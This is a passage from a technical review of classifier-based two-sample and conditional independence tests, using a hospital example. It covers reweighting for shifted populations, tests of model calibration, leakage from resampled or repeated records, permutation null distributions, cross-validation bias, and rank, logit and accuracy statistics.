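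Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nearest-Neighbor Sampling Based Conditional Independence Testing*, keep the nearest-neighbour step but use it differently. For each held-out record they take X from the record with the nearest z, repeat this many times with different subsets of the data, and build a null distribution from the results. Their statistic uses classifiers to estimate the conditional mutual information, which measures the information X gives about Y beyond what Z gives and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. They chose it because a statistic that measures only the dependence between X and Y can raise type I errors or lose power on a chain like the one from age to severity to stay. To save time, they compute only the mutual information between X and Y, ignoring Z, on the resampled data. Resampled X values can still be related to Y through Z, so this quantity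 is usually too large, which makes the test less likely to reject.

Li and colleagues prove that the type I error approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. They also show that nearest-neighbour sampling reproduces the distribution of X given Z better than two neural-network methods when Z has 50 variables. But both demonstrations use easy cases. In one, X does not depend on Z. In the other, Z explains only about 5% of the variance of X, by a quick calculation from their settings, so even a randomly chosen record would be a fairly good match. *Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (2024) still uses the same nearest-neighbour sampling in its classifier-based estimate of conditional mutual information.

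### Reweighting when the patients have changed

A conditional two-sample test has the null hypothesis that the distribution of an outcome Y given a record X is the same in both samples, even if the distribution of X has changed. For example, a hospital whose patients are older this month may want to know whether patients of the same age still have the same outcomes, because that determines whether last month's risk model still applies.

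An ordinary C2ST on the pairs (x, y) would reject just because the ages differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) removes the shift in X by weighting each of this month's records by r(x), the density of x last month divided by its density this month. If 70% of patients were under 65 last month and 50% are this month, a younger patient gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and an older one 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After weighting, this month's sample has last month's mix of ages, so any remaining difference must be in the outcomes.

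The weights are used both to train the classifier and to compute its accuracy. The test statistic is the fraction of last month's records that the classifier gets right, plus the weighted fraction of this month's that it gets right, minus 1, all divided by the standard error. Under the null hypothesis, the weighted sample has the same distribution as last month's, so the two fractions add up to 1 on average for any classifier, as they do for samples of unequal size.

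In practice the hospital has to estimate r(x), which is the difficult part. Lee and colleagues prove that when X is continuous, a test that controls type I errors for every possible pair of distributions has power of at most its level alpha against any alternative. For a test of this hypothesis to be useful, the analyst therefore has to assume something about the distributions. Here the analyst assumes that the weights are not too extreme and are estimated very accurately, which is why Lee and colleagues use 80% of the data set aside for inference to estimate the weights and only 20% to compute the statistic.

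Their simulations strained the assumption. With ten variables and bounded weights, the classifier test had a type I error rate of 21.6% at a sample size of 200, against a nominal 5%. The rate fell to 9.6% at 1,000 and 6.4% at 2,000, where the power was 99%. With unbounded weights, the test controlled type I error, but its power never exceeded 9%, even at 2,000. On a dataset of superconducting materials with 81 variables, the classifier tests rejected too often when the weights were estimated by linear logistic regression, and did much better with a more flexible logistic regression. The shift in that experiment made the logarithm of r(x) a quadratic function of one variable, which a linear model cannot fit.

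Lee and colleagues also offer a method that avoids the weights by treating the month as another variable. The distribution of the outcome given the record is the same in both months exactly when the outcome and the month are independent given the record, so any conditional independence test can be used. These tests assume that the number of records from each month is random, but the hospital's numbers are fixed, so Lee and colleagues draw a random number of records from each month and discard the few left over.

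### Labels drawn from a model's own probabilities

The last construction tests a predictive model. Suppose the hospital's risk model gives each patient a probability of being readmitted within a month. How often its most likely answer is right is a poor measure of whether the probabilities are correct. If every patient really had a 50% chance of readmission, a model that gave everyone 50% would be perfect and one that gave everyone 100% would be badly wrong, but both would predict the outcome correctly only half the time.

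*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, by Yuchen Chen and Jing Lei, tests the model's probabilities directly. The analyst needs patients whose data weren't used to fit the model, and must be able to draw labels from the model but doesn't need to know how it works.

1. Take each patient's record X_i with the real outcome Y_i.
2. Copy X_i and draw a new outcome Y′_i from the model's probabilities for that patient. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% gets "readmitted" with probability 0.3.
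3. Split the patients into two groups, keeping both versions of each patient together.
4. On one group, train a classifier, which Chen and Lei call the distinguisher, to separate real from resampled outcomes given the record.
5. On the other group, compute T, the fraction of all comparisons between a real and a resampled point in which the resampled point gets the higher score.

If the model's probabilities are right, T is about one half. Every record appears equally often in both samples, so only the outcome can help the distinguisher tell them apart. This is the hospital's conditional problem with every weight equal to one, because the analyst copied the X values and there is no shift to correct. The distinguisher's task is also simpler than the model's. It chooses between two answers however many labels the model predicts, and it needs to find only some of the model's errors for the test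 to have power.

Chen and Lei also give a cross-fitted version, which averages T over folds of patients. Because the folds' scores depend on one another, the normal approximation needs a further condition, which they call stability. When one training patient is replaced, the change in the distinguisher's scores must stay slightly below about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 patients. The randomness in the average then comes mainly from the patients being scored. For methods built on averages over the data, the scores usually change by about 1/n, which is well below the limit. The condition can be hard to check for more complicated methods, and the simple split does not need it.

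No fitted model is exactly right, so Chen and Lei test whether the model is close enough. They measure its distance from the truth by ρ, the amount by which the ideal distinguisher's AUC exceeds one half. AUC is the probability that a random resampled point outscores a random real one, which is the quantity T estimates, so ρ runs from 0 to 0.5. The analyst chooses a tolerance δ and rejects the claim that ρ is below δ if

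√n (T − δ − ½) / σ̂ > z_α,

where σ̂ is an estimated standard deviation, n is the number of patients scored and z_α is the same quantile as before. A poor distinguisher only makes the test more lenient, because none can have a higher AUC than the ideal one.

Alternatively, the analyst can report the smallest tolerance at which the test does not reject. If 1,000 patients give T = 0.56 and σ̂ = 0.4, this tolerance is 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.4/√1,000 ≈ 0.039, so we have 95% confidence that ρ is at least 0.039. The value of ρ is between half the total variation distance, as defined earlier, and the full distance. Chen and Lei instead put ρ between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance, but the proof they rely on, by Cai, Lei and Roeder, uses the whole integral of |p − q|, which is twice the usual distance.

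Their simulations used 200 normally distributed variables and a logistic model. When the model was exactly right, the cross-fitted test rejected it in 4.8%, 5.2% and 3.6% of 500 trials with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 records, and the split version in 5.4%, 5.4% and 4.4%. To test a wrong model, they reversed the sign of every coefficient, which gives a ρ of about 0.45 (the maximum is 0.5). Cross-fitting had more power than splitting at every sample size, and both had more power than GRASP, an earlier test by Javanmard and Mehrabi that draws several artificial outcomes for each record and ranks the real one among them. The comparison with GRASP is rough because the two methods measure distance differently, and a model with every sign reversed is unusually easy to reject. In another experiment, where only five of the 200 variables mattered, a distinguisher built to pick out a few variables had clearly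 more power than ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

Chen and Lei then compared three models on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), each with ten labels. They trained each model on 10,000 images and tested it on the other 60,000 with an XGBoost distinguisher.

| Model | Digits: accuracy | Digits: radius | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: radius |
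|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 95% | 0.014 | 87% | 0.021 |

On the digits, the random forest and XGBoost are equally accurate, but the forest's radius is almost nine times as large. The forest's most likely label is usually right, though its probabilities are well off. Chen and Lei conclude that XGBoost is the better classifier for the task. However, the radius is a lower bound that depends on the distinguisher. An XGBoost distinguisher might be worse at finding the errors of an XGBoost model than those of a random forest, so the comparison is worth repeating with another distinguisher.

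The idea behind the test has a close relative in research on algorithmic fairness. In 2021 Dwork and colleagues introduced *outcome indistinguishability*, which asks whether anyone could tell a model's simulated outcomes from real ones. Chen and Lei give its most basic form, for yes-or-no outcomes. Fix a set of distinguishers 𝒜 and a tolerance ε. The model is outcome indistinguishable if, for every A in 𝒜,

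|P(A(X, Y) = 1) − P(A(X, Y′) = 1)| ≤ ε,

where Y is the real outcome and Y′ is one drawn from the model's probability. This is a property of the model, and it is relative to 𝒜, so a model may satisfy it for simple distinguishers and fail for complex ones. The test is a way to look for violations in data. It trains one distinguisher on the patients at hand and measures the gap by ranks. A significant gap shows that a distinguisher exists that can separate the outcomes. If the test finds no gap, another distinguisher might still do so.

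Both ideas are stricter than calibration, which requires only that, for example, 30% of patients given a 30% risk are readmitted. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be calibrated, but a distinguisher could tell its simulated outcomes from the real ones by learning that the sickest patients are readmitted more often in the real data.

### Resampled records are not new records

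When the analyst makes the second sample from the first, the two share data, so a careless split into training and held-out records can invalidate the test. The simplest example is the bootstrap, which draws records with replacement from an existing sample.

Suppose the hospital wants to check that its C2ST behaves properly when nothing has changed. It makes a pretend "this month" by drawing 1,000 records with replacement from last month's 1,000, then pools the 2,000 records and splits them at random into training and held-out halves. For each held-out record, the classifier looks for exact copies in the training half and predicts their most common label. If there are no copies or the labels are tied, it guesses at random. Its accuracy is about 39%, not the 50% we might expect.

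Each of last month's records appears once as the original and, on average, once more as a draw. The number of times a record is drawn is close to Poisson with mean 1, and each draw goes into the training half with probability one half.

- **The held-out record is an original.** The only copies it can have in the training half are draws, which carry the label "this month". There is at least one with probability 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.393, and the classifier is then wrong. Otherwise it flips a coin. Its accuracy is 0.607/2 ≈ 0.303.
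- **The held-out record is a draw.** Half the time the original is also held out, and the classifier is right if another draw is in the training half and flips a coin if not, so its accuracy is 0.393 + 0.303 ≈ 0.697. In the other half of cases the original is in the training half and votes for "last month". One other draw only ties the vote, and it takes two or more to win it, so the accuracy is 0.303/2 + 0.090 ≈ 0.242. The average is 0.469.

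The two cases are equally common, so the overall accuracy is (0.303 + 0.469)/2 ≈ 0.386. On 1,000 held-out records, that is more than seven standard deviations below one half. A one-sided test would never reject, and this deficit would hide a real difference of a few points. A two-sided test would reject almost every time, even though nothing has changed.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a rule predicts "this month" if the training half contains a copy labelled "last month", and "last month" otherwise. It is always right about originals, since each appears only once in last month's data, and right about draws whenever the original is in the training half. Its accuracy is 75%, again with no change in the patients. Pairs that share an X value cause the same problem. If an analyst pooled Chen and Lei's real and resampled outcomes and split them without keeping each patient's pair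 together, half of the held-out points would have the same patient's other outcome in the training half, with the opposite label. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest X would be right only 25% of the time.

Resampling from separate data removes the link between the two samples. Sen and colleagues do this by taking neighbours from a third group of records. But drawing with replacement can still put copies of one record on both sides of the split. If the hospital drew its pretend month this way from 1,000 other records, the memorising classifier would recognise repeated draws, and its accuracy would be about 60%. The analyst should draw each record at most once or keep all its copies on the same side of the split. Repeats can also be a real difference between the samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that if an image generator has memorised its training pictures, a large enough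 set of its output will contain repeats that a fresh set of real pictures does not, and the test can detect them.

The other remedy is to split the data first and then resample within each half, so that linked records stay in the same half. Cai, Lei and Roeder shift their pairs this way, and Chen and Lei keep both versions of a patient in the same fold. In the bootstrap example, this returns the expected accuracy to one half, but the binomial distribution is still wrong because the held-out draws are copies of the held-out originals. If the classifier gives each answer about half the time, the accuracy has half the variance that the binomial formula assumes. The usual 5% cutoff then produces a false alarm only about 1% of the time, so the test is safe but loses power.

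The test must also account for the link between each real outcome and its resampled one when computing the null distribution. Chen and Lei treat the record, the real outcome and the resampled outcome as one observation and estimate the variance from these triples. When the tolerance is zero, an exact permutation test also works for their problem. If the model's probabilities are right, a patient's real and resampled outcomes are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the test can randomly swap them within each patient. Shuffling the labels across all patients would break up the pairs and give the wrong null distribution.

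## When can the p-value be trusted?

A p-value from a classifier two-sample test is right if its null distribution is right, which depends on how the analyst drew, labelled and split the records. A poor classifier reduces power without raising the type I error rate. In the 2021 version of their paper, Ramdas and colleagues, now including Ilmun Kim, prove that power approaches 1 as the data grow if the classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount, however small. Under mild technical conditions, this holds for every kind of classifier and any number of variables.

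### The condition on the held-out labels

The test requires the held-out labels to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, given the held-out records and the trained classifier. This means that every rearrangement of the labels is equally likely. The records and the classifier determine the 1,000 predictions, so once they are given, only the assignment of labels to records is random.

When the records are independent draws and the split is clean, the condition follows from P = Q. A held-out record's values then carry no information about its month, and neither does the classifier, because it was trained on other records. The condition fails if the held-out labels influenced the classifier, or if some held-out records are linked to each other or to training records, as the bootstrap copies were in the last section. The conformal p-values in the next section also rely on exchangeability.

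### Null distributions for different designs

The simplest case is when each label is chosen at random. For each of the 1,000 held-out places, the hospital tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take an unused record from last month or this month. If P = Q, the label is independent of the record, so any classifier's answer is right with probability one half. Because the tosses are independent, the number of correct answers follows the Binomial(n_te, ½) distribution exactly, at any sample size. Hediger and colleagues assume data of this kind when they use the binomial test. An analyst who generates one of the samples can easily arrange this. The hospital would need a few spare records from each month, since 1,000 tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads.

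More often the analyst fixes the numbers, say 500 held-out records from each month. Let a be the probability that the classifier labels a random patient "this month". Under the null hypothesis a is the same for both months. The number of correct answers is then Binomial(500, a) for this month's records plus Binomial(500, 1 − a) for last month's. The two means add up to 500, and each variance is 500a(1 − a), so

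variance of the accuracy = a(1 − a)/n_te.

With fixed class counts, the variance of the accuracy equals the usual 0.25/n_te if the classifier gives each answer half the time. If it answers "this month" 90% of the time, the variance is only 0.09/n_te. With 1,000 held-out records, the standard deviation then falls from 1.58 percentage points to 0.95, and the usual cutoff of 527 correct answers gives a false alarm about 0.3% of the time instead of 5%. The binomial test is therefore conservative, so it remains valid but loses power. The 0.16/n_te difference comes from chance variation in the class counts. When labels are assigned by coin flips, a classifier that nearly always answers "this month" scores well whenever more records happen to get that label. Fixing the counts removes this variation.

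The standard C2ST procedure described earlier, which pools 2,000 records and splits them once at random, matches neither case. The pool has exactly 1,000 records from each month, so if the training half gets 520 of this month's records, the held-out half gets 480. A classifier tends to favour the month that is more common in its training data, and that month is less common in the held-out half. In the extreme case, a classifier ignores the records and always predicts the training majority. Its average accuracy would be 49.1% with the hospital's numbers, and 41.4% with only 10 records from each month, split at random into equal halves. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one record at a time and trains on the rest, this classifier would get every record wrong, because removing a record always puts its own month in the minority.

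The labels here are not fair coin tosses, but they are still exchangeable. Given that 480 of the held-out records come from this month, every arrangement of those 480 labels is equally likely. The hospital can avoid the problem by splitting each month's records separately, so that both halves contain 500 from each month, or by using the average of the two months' error rates as its statistic.

Such effects may explain a result of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, who shuffle a balanced pool before splitting it. In two experiments on real data with about 200 held-out records, their neural-network test rejected a true null hypothesis only 0.2% of the time, while the six other tests mostly did so around 1% of the time. They did not investigate why.

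### The studentised test

The statistic T, introduced earlier for unequal samples, is the average of the two months' error rates minus one half, divided by a standard error estimated from the same data. This division is called studentising. Ramdas and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when T is below −z_α. Under the null hypothesis, the true error rates are a and 1 − a, so the standard error adapts to how strongly the classifier favours one answer.

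Suppose the hospital's classifier again gets 540 of 1,000 held-out records right, but labels 700 of them "this month". It correctly labels 370 of this month's 500 patients and 170 of last month's 500, so its error rates are 26% and 66%. The studentised statistic is −2.77 and its p-value is about 0.003, compared with 0.006 from the binomial test. Hediger and colleagues show that, given the class counts, the variance is never larger than the binomial variance, and conclude that the studentised test has at least as much power.

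The normal approximation needs large samples and error rates that converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. It can fail badly when a classifier almost always gives the same answer. Suppose a classifier labels only three of the 1,000 held-out patients "this month", and all three really are from this month. The statistic is −1.74 and the p-value is 0.041, so the test rejects at the 5% level. But under the null hypothesis, three patients labeled this way would all be from this month about one time in eight. If the classifier gives the same answer every time, the standard error is zero and the statistic is undefined. Hediger and colleagues count that as a failure to reject. Their proof that the test is valid for large samples adds a small margin to the cutoff to cover these borderline cases, but they omit it in practice because they consider such cases unlikely.

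### Half-permutation and full-permutation

Permutation tests avoid the approximation. Ramdas and colleagues describe two schemes. Half-permutation keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels:

1. Train the classifier on the training half and record its accuracy a* on the held-out half.
2. Shuffle the labels among the held-out records, keeping the number from each month the same, and compute the accuracy of the same classifier against the shuffled labels. Repeat this P times.
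3. Sort all P + 1 accuracies, including a*. Let k be (1 − α)(P + 1), rounded up.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if a* is larger than the k-th smallest accuracy.

Full-permutation changes only the second step. The analyst shuffles the labels of all 2,000 records, splits the records into training and held-out halves with the same composition as before, trains a new classifier on the training half and measures its accuracy on the held-out half.

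Both schemes are valid at any sample size. Under the null hypothesis, the real accuracy is exchangeable with the shuffled ones, so it is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list and lands in the top 5% with probability at most 5%. Ties only make rejection rarer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives this argument for permutation p-values in general. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) proves a similar result for a test that refits its model on every permutation. That test is valid for any choice of model, provided the permutations leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged.

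The p-value is (b + 1)/(P + 1), where P is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as the real one. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 999 shuffles, 4 of which do at least as well as the real labels, for a p-value of 0.005. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles. Leaving out these ones makes little difference with 999 shuffles, but with 20 it would raise the type I error rate at the 5% level to 2/21, or 9.5%.

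The number of shuffles, P, also limits power. Ramdas and colleagues prove that both schemes detect any difference the classifier can learn, given enough data, if P is larger than (1 − α)/α. At the 5% level this means at least 20 shuffles, however large the samples are. With 18, even a real accuracy higher than all the shuffled ones would have a p-value of 1/19, or 0.053, which is too large to reject. Twenty is a bare minimum. If a result would have a p-value of 0.01 with unlimited shuffles, a test with 20 shuffles rejects only when all 20 shuffled accuracies fall below the real one, which happens 82% of the time. With 999 shuffles it would almost always reject.

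When the test statistic is accuracy, half-permutation needs no simulation. The classifier's answers and the class counts stay fixed across shuffles, so the number of this month's patients that the classifier labels correctly follows a hypergeometric distribution. Using every possible shuffle is therefore equivalent to Fisher's exact test on the table of predicted against real months. In the example with 700 "this month" answers, the exact p-value is about 0.004. For the classifier that labelled three patients "this month", it is 0.125, as it should be. Full-permutation requires retraining the classifier for every shuffle, but Ramdas and colleagues think it may have more power, because half-permutation accuracies can take fewer distinct values, which may make the cutoff too strict.

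### Scoring the training data

Half-permutation requires a classifier trained without the held-out labels. If the analyst trains on all the records, scores the same records and then shuffles the labels without retraining, the test will reject almost every time.

Suppose the hospital's forty measurements are independent normal variables and nothing has changed between the months. The forty pairs of monthly averages still differ slightly by chance. A linear discriminant fitted to all 2,000 records uses all these differences, so its accuracy on the same records is about Φ(½√(2 × 40/1,000)), or 55.6%. If we shuffle the labels without refitting the classifier, its accuracy drops to about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The accuracy on the real labels is then five standard deviations above the shuffled average, and the p-value is as small as the number of shuffles allows.

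When the classifier is retrained after every shuffle, as in Friedman's method, each new classifier also reaches about 55.6%, so the original no longer stands out. It is less clear whether an analyst should prefer this to holding data out when both tests are valid. Ramdas and colleagues compared the two on normally distributed samples with 200 records each and 200 variables, using full permutation for both. Holding data out gave slightly more power. In further simulations with few variables or small samples, scoring the training data tended to do better.

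### Adding up cross-validated accuracies

The binomial formula assumes independent scores, so it does not strictly apply to the total number of correct answers from all the folds of a cross-fitted test, where, as noted earlier, the scores depend on one another.

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the damage. They generated 10,000 random datasets for each setting, with no relation between the variables and the labels, and classified them with a linear discriminant. With 100 records and 40 variables, the tests rejected at the 5% level this often:

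| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0% | 5% |

With 50 records, the binomial test's rejection rate under leave-one-out rose to 10%. The test can reject too often or too rarely because two effects work in opposite directions. The classifiers share training data, so their answers tend to rise and fall together, which makes the overall accuracy more variable than the binomial formula predicts. Repeating the procedure with different folds and averaging makes the accuracy less variable, but the formula is still based on 100 records. With five folds the two effects happened to cancel. The type of classifier and the number of variables matter too. With leave-one-out and a linear support vector machine (a classifier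 that places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes), the binomial test rejected 13% of the time with 40 variables and 2% with 10,000. No single adjustment to the cutoff could fix all these cases. The permutation test, which repeated the whole cross-validation after each shuffle, rejected 4% or 5% of the time throughout.

Noirhomme and colleagues then reanalyzed two clinical datasets. In one, 16 patients with severe brain damage had tried to answer questions through a brain-computer interface, in a test of whether they could follow commands. Chance was 25%, and three patients had accuracies of 50%, 50% and 57% on 14 questions, all significant by the binomial test. The permutation p-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one result remained significant, and none did after a correction for testing 16 people. In the other dataset, a classifier used brain scans of 29 people to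 separate patients with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with 62% accuracy. That was below the binomial cutoff of 66% but significant by the permutation test.

*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* shows that a test's result can easily change with what the analyst counts as a trial. A binomial test that treated 15 blocks of brain-scan data as 15 coin tosses gave no false positives in 1,000 datasets with no real difference. When the analysis tested each block ten times and counted every repetition as a new toss, it greatly exaggerated the significance.

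Averaging results over many random splits and applying a t-test has the same flaw. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example in which two algorithms are compared over 50 splits, with an average difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.000055. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test, which increases the variance to allow for the overlap between training sets, gives 0.091. Using an ordinary t-test to compare accuracies from 50 overlapping splits with one half would overstate the evidence in the same way.

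Cross-validation can also push accuracy well below chance. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, trace this to a dependence between the averages of the training and test sets. With three folds, the difference between the two classes' averages in the whole dataset is one third of the difference in the held-out fold plus two thirds of the difference in the training folds. If the overall difference is close to zero, the training difference must be about minus half the held-out difference. So if this month's patients are hotter in the training folds, they are cooler in the held-out fold, and the classifier learns the wrong direction. Etzel (2016), in a blog post of the same title, gives an example with 12 points from each of two normal distributions with means 0.1 and −0.1. In one of the three folds, the classifier got only one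 of eight held-out points right.

If P = Q and every fold has equal numbers from each sample, the average accuracy over many datasets is still one half, because each classifier is independent of the records it scores. A long tail of very low accuracies must therefore be balanced by many slightly above one half. Jamalabadi and colleagues report this pattern for small samples and small differences, and it produces too many accuracies that look better than chance. They recommend p-values from randomisation tests instead of the usual formulas. Etzel agrees and finds their explanation of below-chance accuracy convincing, but is suspicious of the odd shapes of their null distributions, which may come from how they permuted the data. She advises treating an accuracy far below chance as a sign of low power or a processing error, not as a discovery.

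Studies disagree on how many folds to use. Jamalabadi and colleagues find that two folds are generally more sensitive than many, although the average accuracy is lower. Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, simulated 1,000 datasets per setting and found that using more folds missed fewer differences but produced more type I errors. The binomial test also missed fewer real differences than the permutation test, which is unsurprising because it rejects too often. Some of the apparent benefit of extra folds may also come from rejecting too often.

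The general fix is to repeat the entire cross-validation for every shuffle of the labels. With large samples, a normal approximation takes less computation. Lee and colleagues prove that, in their conditional test, the cross-fitted accuracy is approximately normal under the null hypothesis for any fixed number of folds, and Chen and Lei prove a similar result for their rank statistic if the classifier is stable. Noirhomme and colleagues' results are consistent with these proofs, because their datasets had at most 100 records, and they suspect classifiers trained on so little data are unstable. They also note that the binomial test is valid when the test set is independent of the training data.

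### Repeated measurements and records linked in time

So far every record has come from a different patient. Suppose instead that each month's 1,000 records come from ten patients with 100 readings each, and the two months have different patients. A random split puts readings from every patient into both halves. The classifier can then learn to recognize individual patients by their readings and use that to predict the month, even if the two groups of patients come from the same population.

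Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, derive the size of this effect for a linear discriminant. With K patients per class and no difference between the classes, the expected accuracy is

1 − (1/π) arctan √( 2(K/ICC − 1) ),

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients. It is one half only when the ICC is zero. With ten patients per month and an ICC of 0.5, the formula gives 55.1%. On 1,000 held-out readings, the binomial test would put the p-value of such an accuracy at about 0.0006. More patients reduce the bias, while more variables increase it, since patients are easier to tell apart on many measurements.

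In real data the effect can be very large. The same study recorded brain activity 30 times from each of twenty people, ten looking at faces and ten at houses. A classifier separated the two kinds of recording with 82.4% accuracy. The researchers then formed artificial classes, each with five people who had seen faces and five who had seen houses, and the accuracy still averaged 78.5%. Most of the classifier's accuracy above chance therefore came from recognising individual people. Compared with the null distribution from these artificial classes, the real result was only just significant, with a p-value just under 0.045.

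The fix is to shuffle whole patients, so that all the readings from one person keep the same label. In another experiment, on brain responses to digits and letters, each of the 20 symbols appeared many times. Shuffling individual readings gave significant results in 16 of 38 recording sessions, while shuffling whole symbols gave them in 11. The number of patients limits how small the p-value can be, since six per class allow 200 balanced regroupings but four allow only 18. The analyst must also know which records belong together and have the same number of groups in each class. The method is slightly conservative when the groups differ greatly.

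Keeping each patient on one side of the split removes the bias in the accuracy, but the analyst still has to shuffle by patient, because 100 readings from one person are not 100 independent observations. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole participants in two datasets of repeated measurements. In one, none of 201 shuffles matched the real result, for a p-value of 0.005. In the other, 9 of 57 did, for a p-value of 0.17. The average of the shuffled statistics is also a useful check, since it should be close to one half, the value expected by chance. In the first dataset it was 0.4993. An earlier version of the analysis had given 0.471, which the researchers took as a sign of a fault.

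Records that are close in time can be linked in the same way. A flu outbreak may fill the emergency department with similar patients for a week, so the hospital's 1,000 records contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted permutations, which preserve the dependence by shuffling only within blocks of data or by shuffling the labels of whole blocks. The hospital could, for instance, shuffle the month labels among whole days. This is reasonable if outbreaks rarely last beyond a day, but a week-long outbreak needs longer blocks, which leaves fewer blocks to shuffle. If whole months differ for ordinary reasons such as the season, the hospital has just one block per label, so there are only two ways to assign the labels and the p-value cannot be below one half. The hospital would need records from more months to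 tell an unusual change from the normal variation between months.

### Tuning on the test set

An analyst who compares several classifiers on the held-out records and picks one has used the held-out labels to make the choice, so those labels are no longer exchangeable given the chosen classifier. We saw earlier that the best of ten useless classifiers has about a 40% chance of a p-value below 0.05. On 1,000 held-out records, its expected accuracy is about 52.4%, just under the usual cutoff of 52.6%.

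The same thing can happen less visibly with cross-validation. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied choosing a classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validated error and then reporting that same error. They created training data in which the two classes had the same distribution, and compared the minimised error with the error on independent data. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that the minimised error was considerably too low, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. Nested cross-validation chooses the settings in an inner loop that uses only the training folds, and measures the error in an outer loop on the fold left out.

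That later study also found that a small sample makes the accuracy more variable but does not by itself bias it upwards. In its simulations, nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test sets stayed at chance for every sample size. Accuracy was too high only when the procedure mixed training and test data. Earlier researchers, who had seen classifiers beat chance on pure noise, especially with few records, had concluded instead that small samples approximate randomness badly.

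Permutation can correct for tuning too, if the analyst repeats the tuning for every shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* compared keeping the chosen settings fixed across shuffles with retuning on each one. Retuning raised the average of the shuffled statistics by 0.044 and their 95th percentile from 0.676 to 0.715. A real result of 0.70 would therefore be significant at the 5% level with fixed settings but not with retuning. The comparison was exploratory and covered one dataset, so the size of the gap may differ on others.

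It is simpler to do all the tuning inside the training set, as the standard procedure requires. Testing again whenever new records arrive also makes a false positive more likely, so tests for streams of data need methods that account for the repeated testing.

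## Is it better to use the probabilities or the thresholded predictions?

The standard C2ST measures accuracy, so it uses only which side of one half each held-out patient's score falls on, and a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Statistics that use the scores themselves, or their order, usually have more power, though accuracy does better in some cases. Statistics that use the order are the safest choice because they work even when the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate.

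### Five statistics

The held-out set contains n₀ records from last month and n₁ from this month, and each record has a score s. The logit of a score is its log odds, L = log(s/(1 − s)), which is zero when s is one half. For an ideal classifier trained on balanced samples, L equals log(q(x)/p(x)).

| Statistic | Formula | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of records on the correct side of s = ½ | The side of one half |
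| AUC, or rank-sum | Share of pairs (one record from each month) in which this month's record scores higher, with ties counting half | The order |
| Mean logit difference | Average L this month − average L last month | The order and the relative spacing |
| Estimated likelihood ratio | Average L this month − log(n₁/n₀) | The odds |
| Squared deviation | Average of (s − π)², where π is this month's share of the pool | The distance from π |

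The last column concerns power only. With a suitable permutation test, all five are valid however bad the scores are.

Accuracy's null distribution is binomial when a coin toss decides each label and hypergeometric when the class counts are fixed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab acknowledge that right-or-wrong outcomes can have high variance, and point out that a real-valued measure of the classifier's error could replace them.

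To compute the AUC, rank all the held-out scores together and let W be the sum of this month's ranks. Then

AUC = (W − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₀n₁).

Using the AUC as the test statistic gives the Mann-Whitney test applied to the scores. If P = Q, the scores are exchangeable, so when there are no ties the distribution of the AUC depends only on n₀ and n₁. Its mean is ½ and its variance is (n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(12n₀n₁). With 500 held-out records from each month, the standard deviation is 0.018, and the test rejects at the 5% level when the AUC exceeds about 53%. Replacing every score with its logit, its square or any other increasing function of it doesn't change the AUC.

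In *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem*, Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2023) use half the data to learn a scoring function that ranks one sample's records above the other's as often as possible, a task called bipartite ranking. They then apply a rank test to the scores of the other half, so the test depends only on the order of the scores. The learner doesn't need to estimate probabilities. The best possible ranking orders records by the density ratio, as an ideal classifier would. The paper proves finite-sample bounds on the type I and type II errors.

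The mean logit difference comes from *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019). With an ideal classifier, it estimates the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under Q minus its average under P. Shuffling the months among the stored logits gives the null distribution, which is approximately normal for large samples. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the permutation p-value unchanged, so the test tolerates a classifier that is uniformly overconfident or leans towards one month. However, a few wildly wrong logits can ruin the test, because logits are unbounded.

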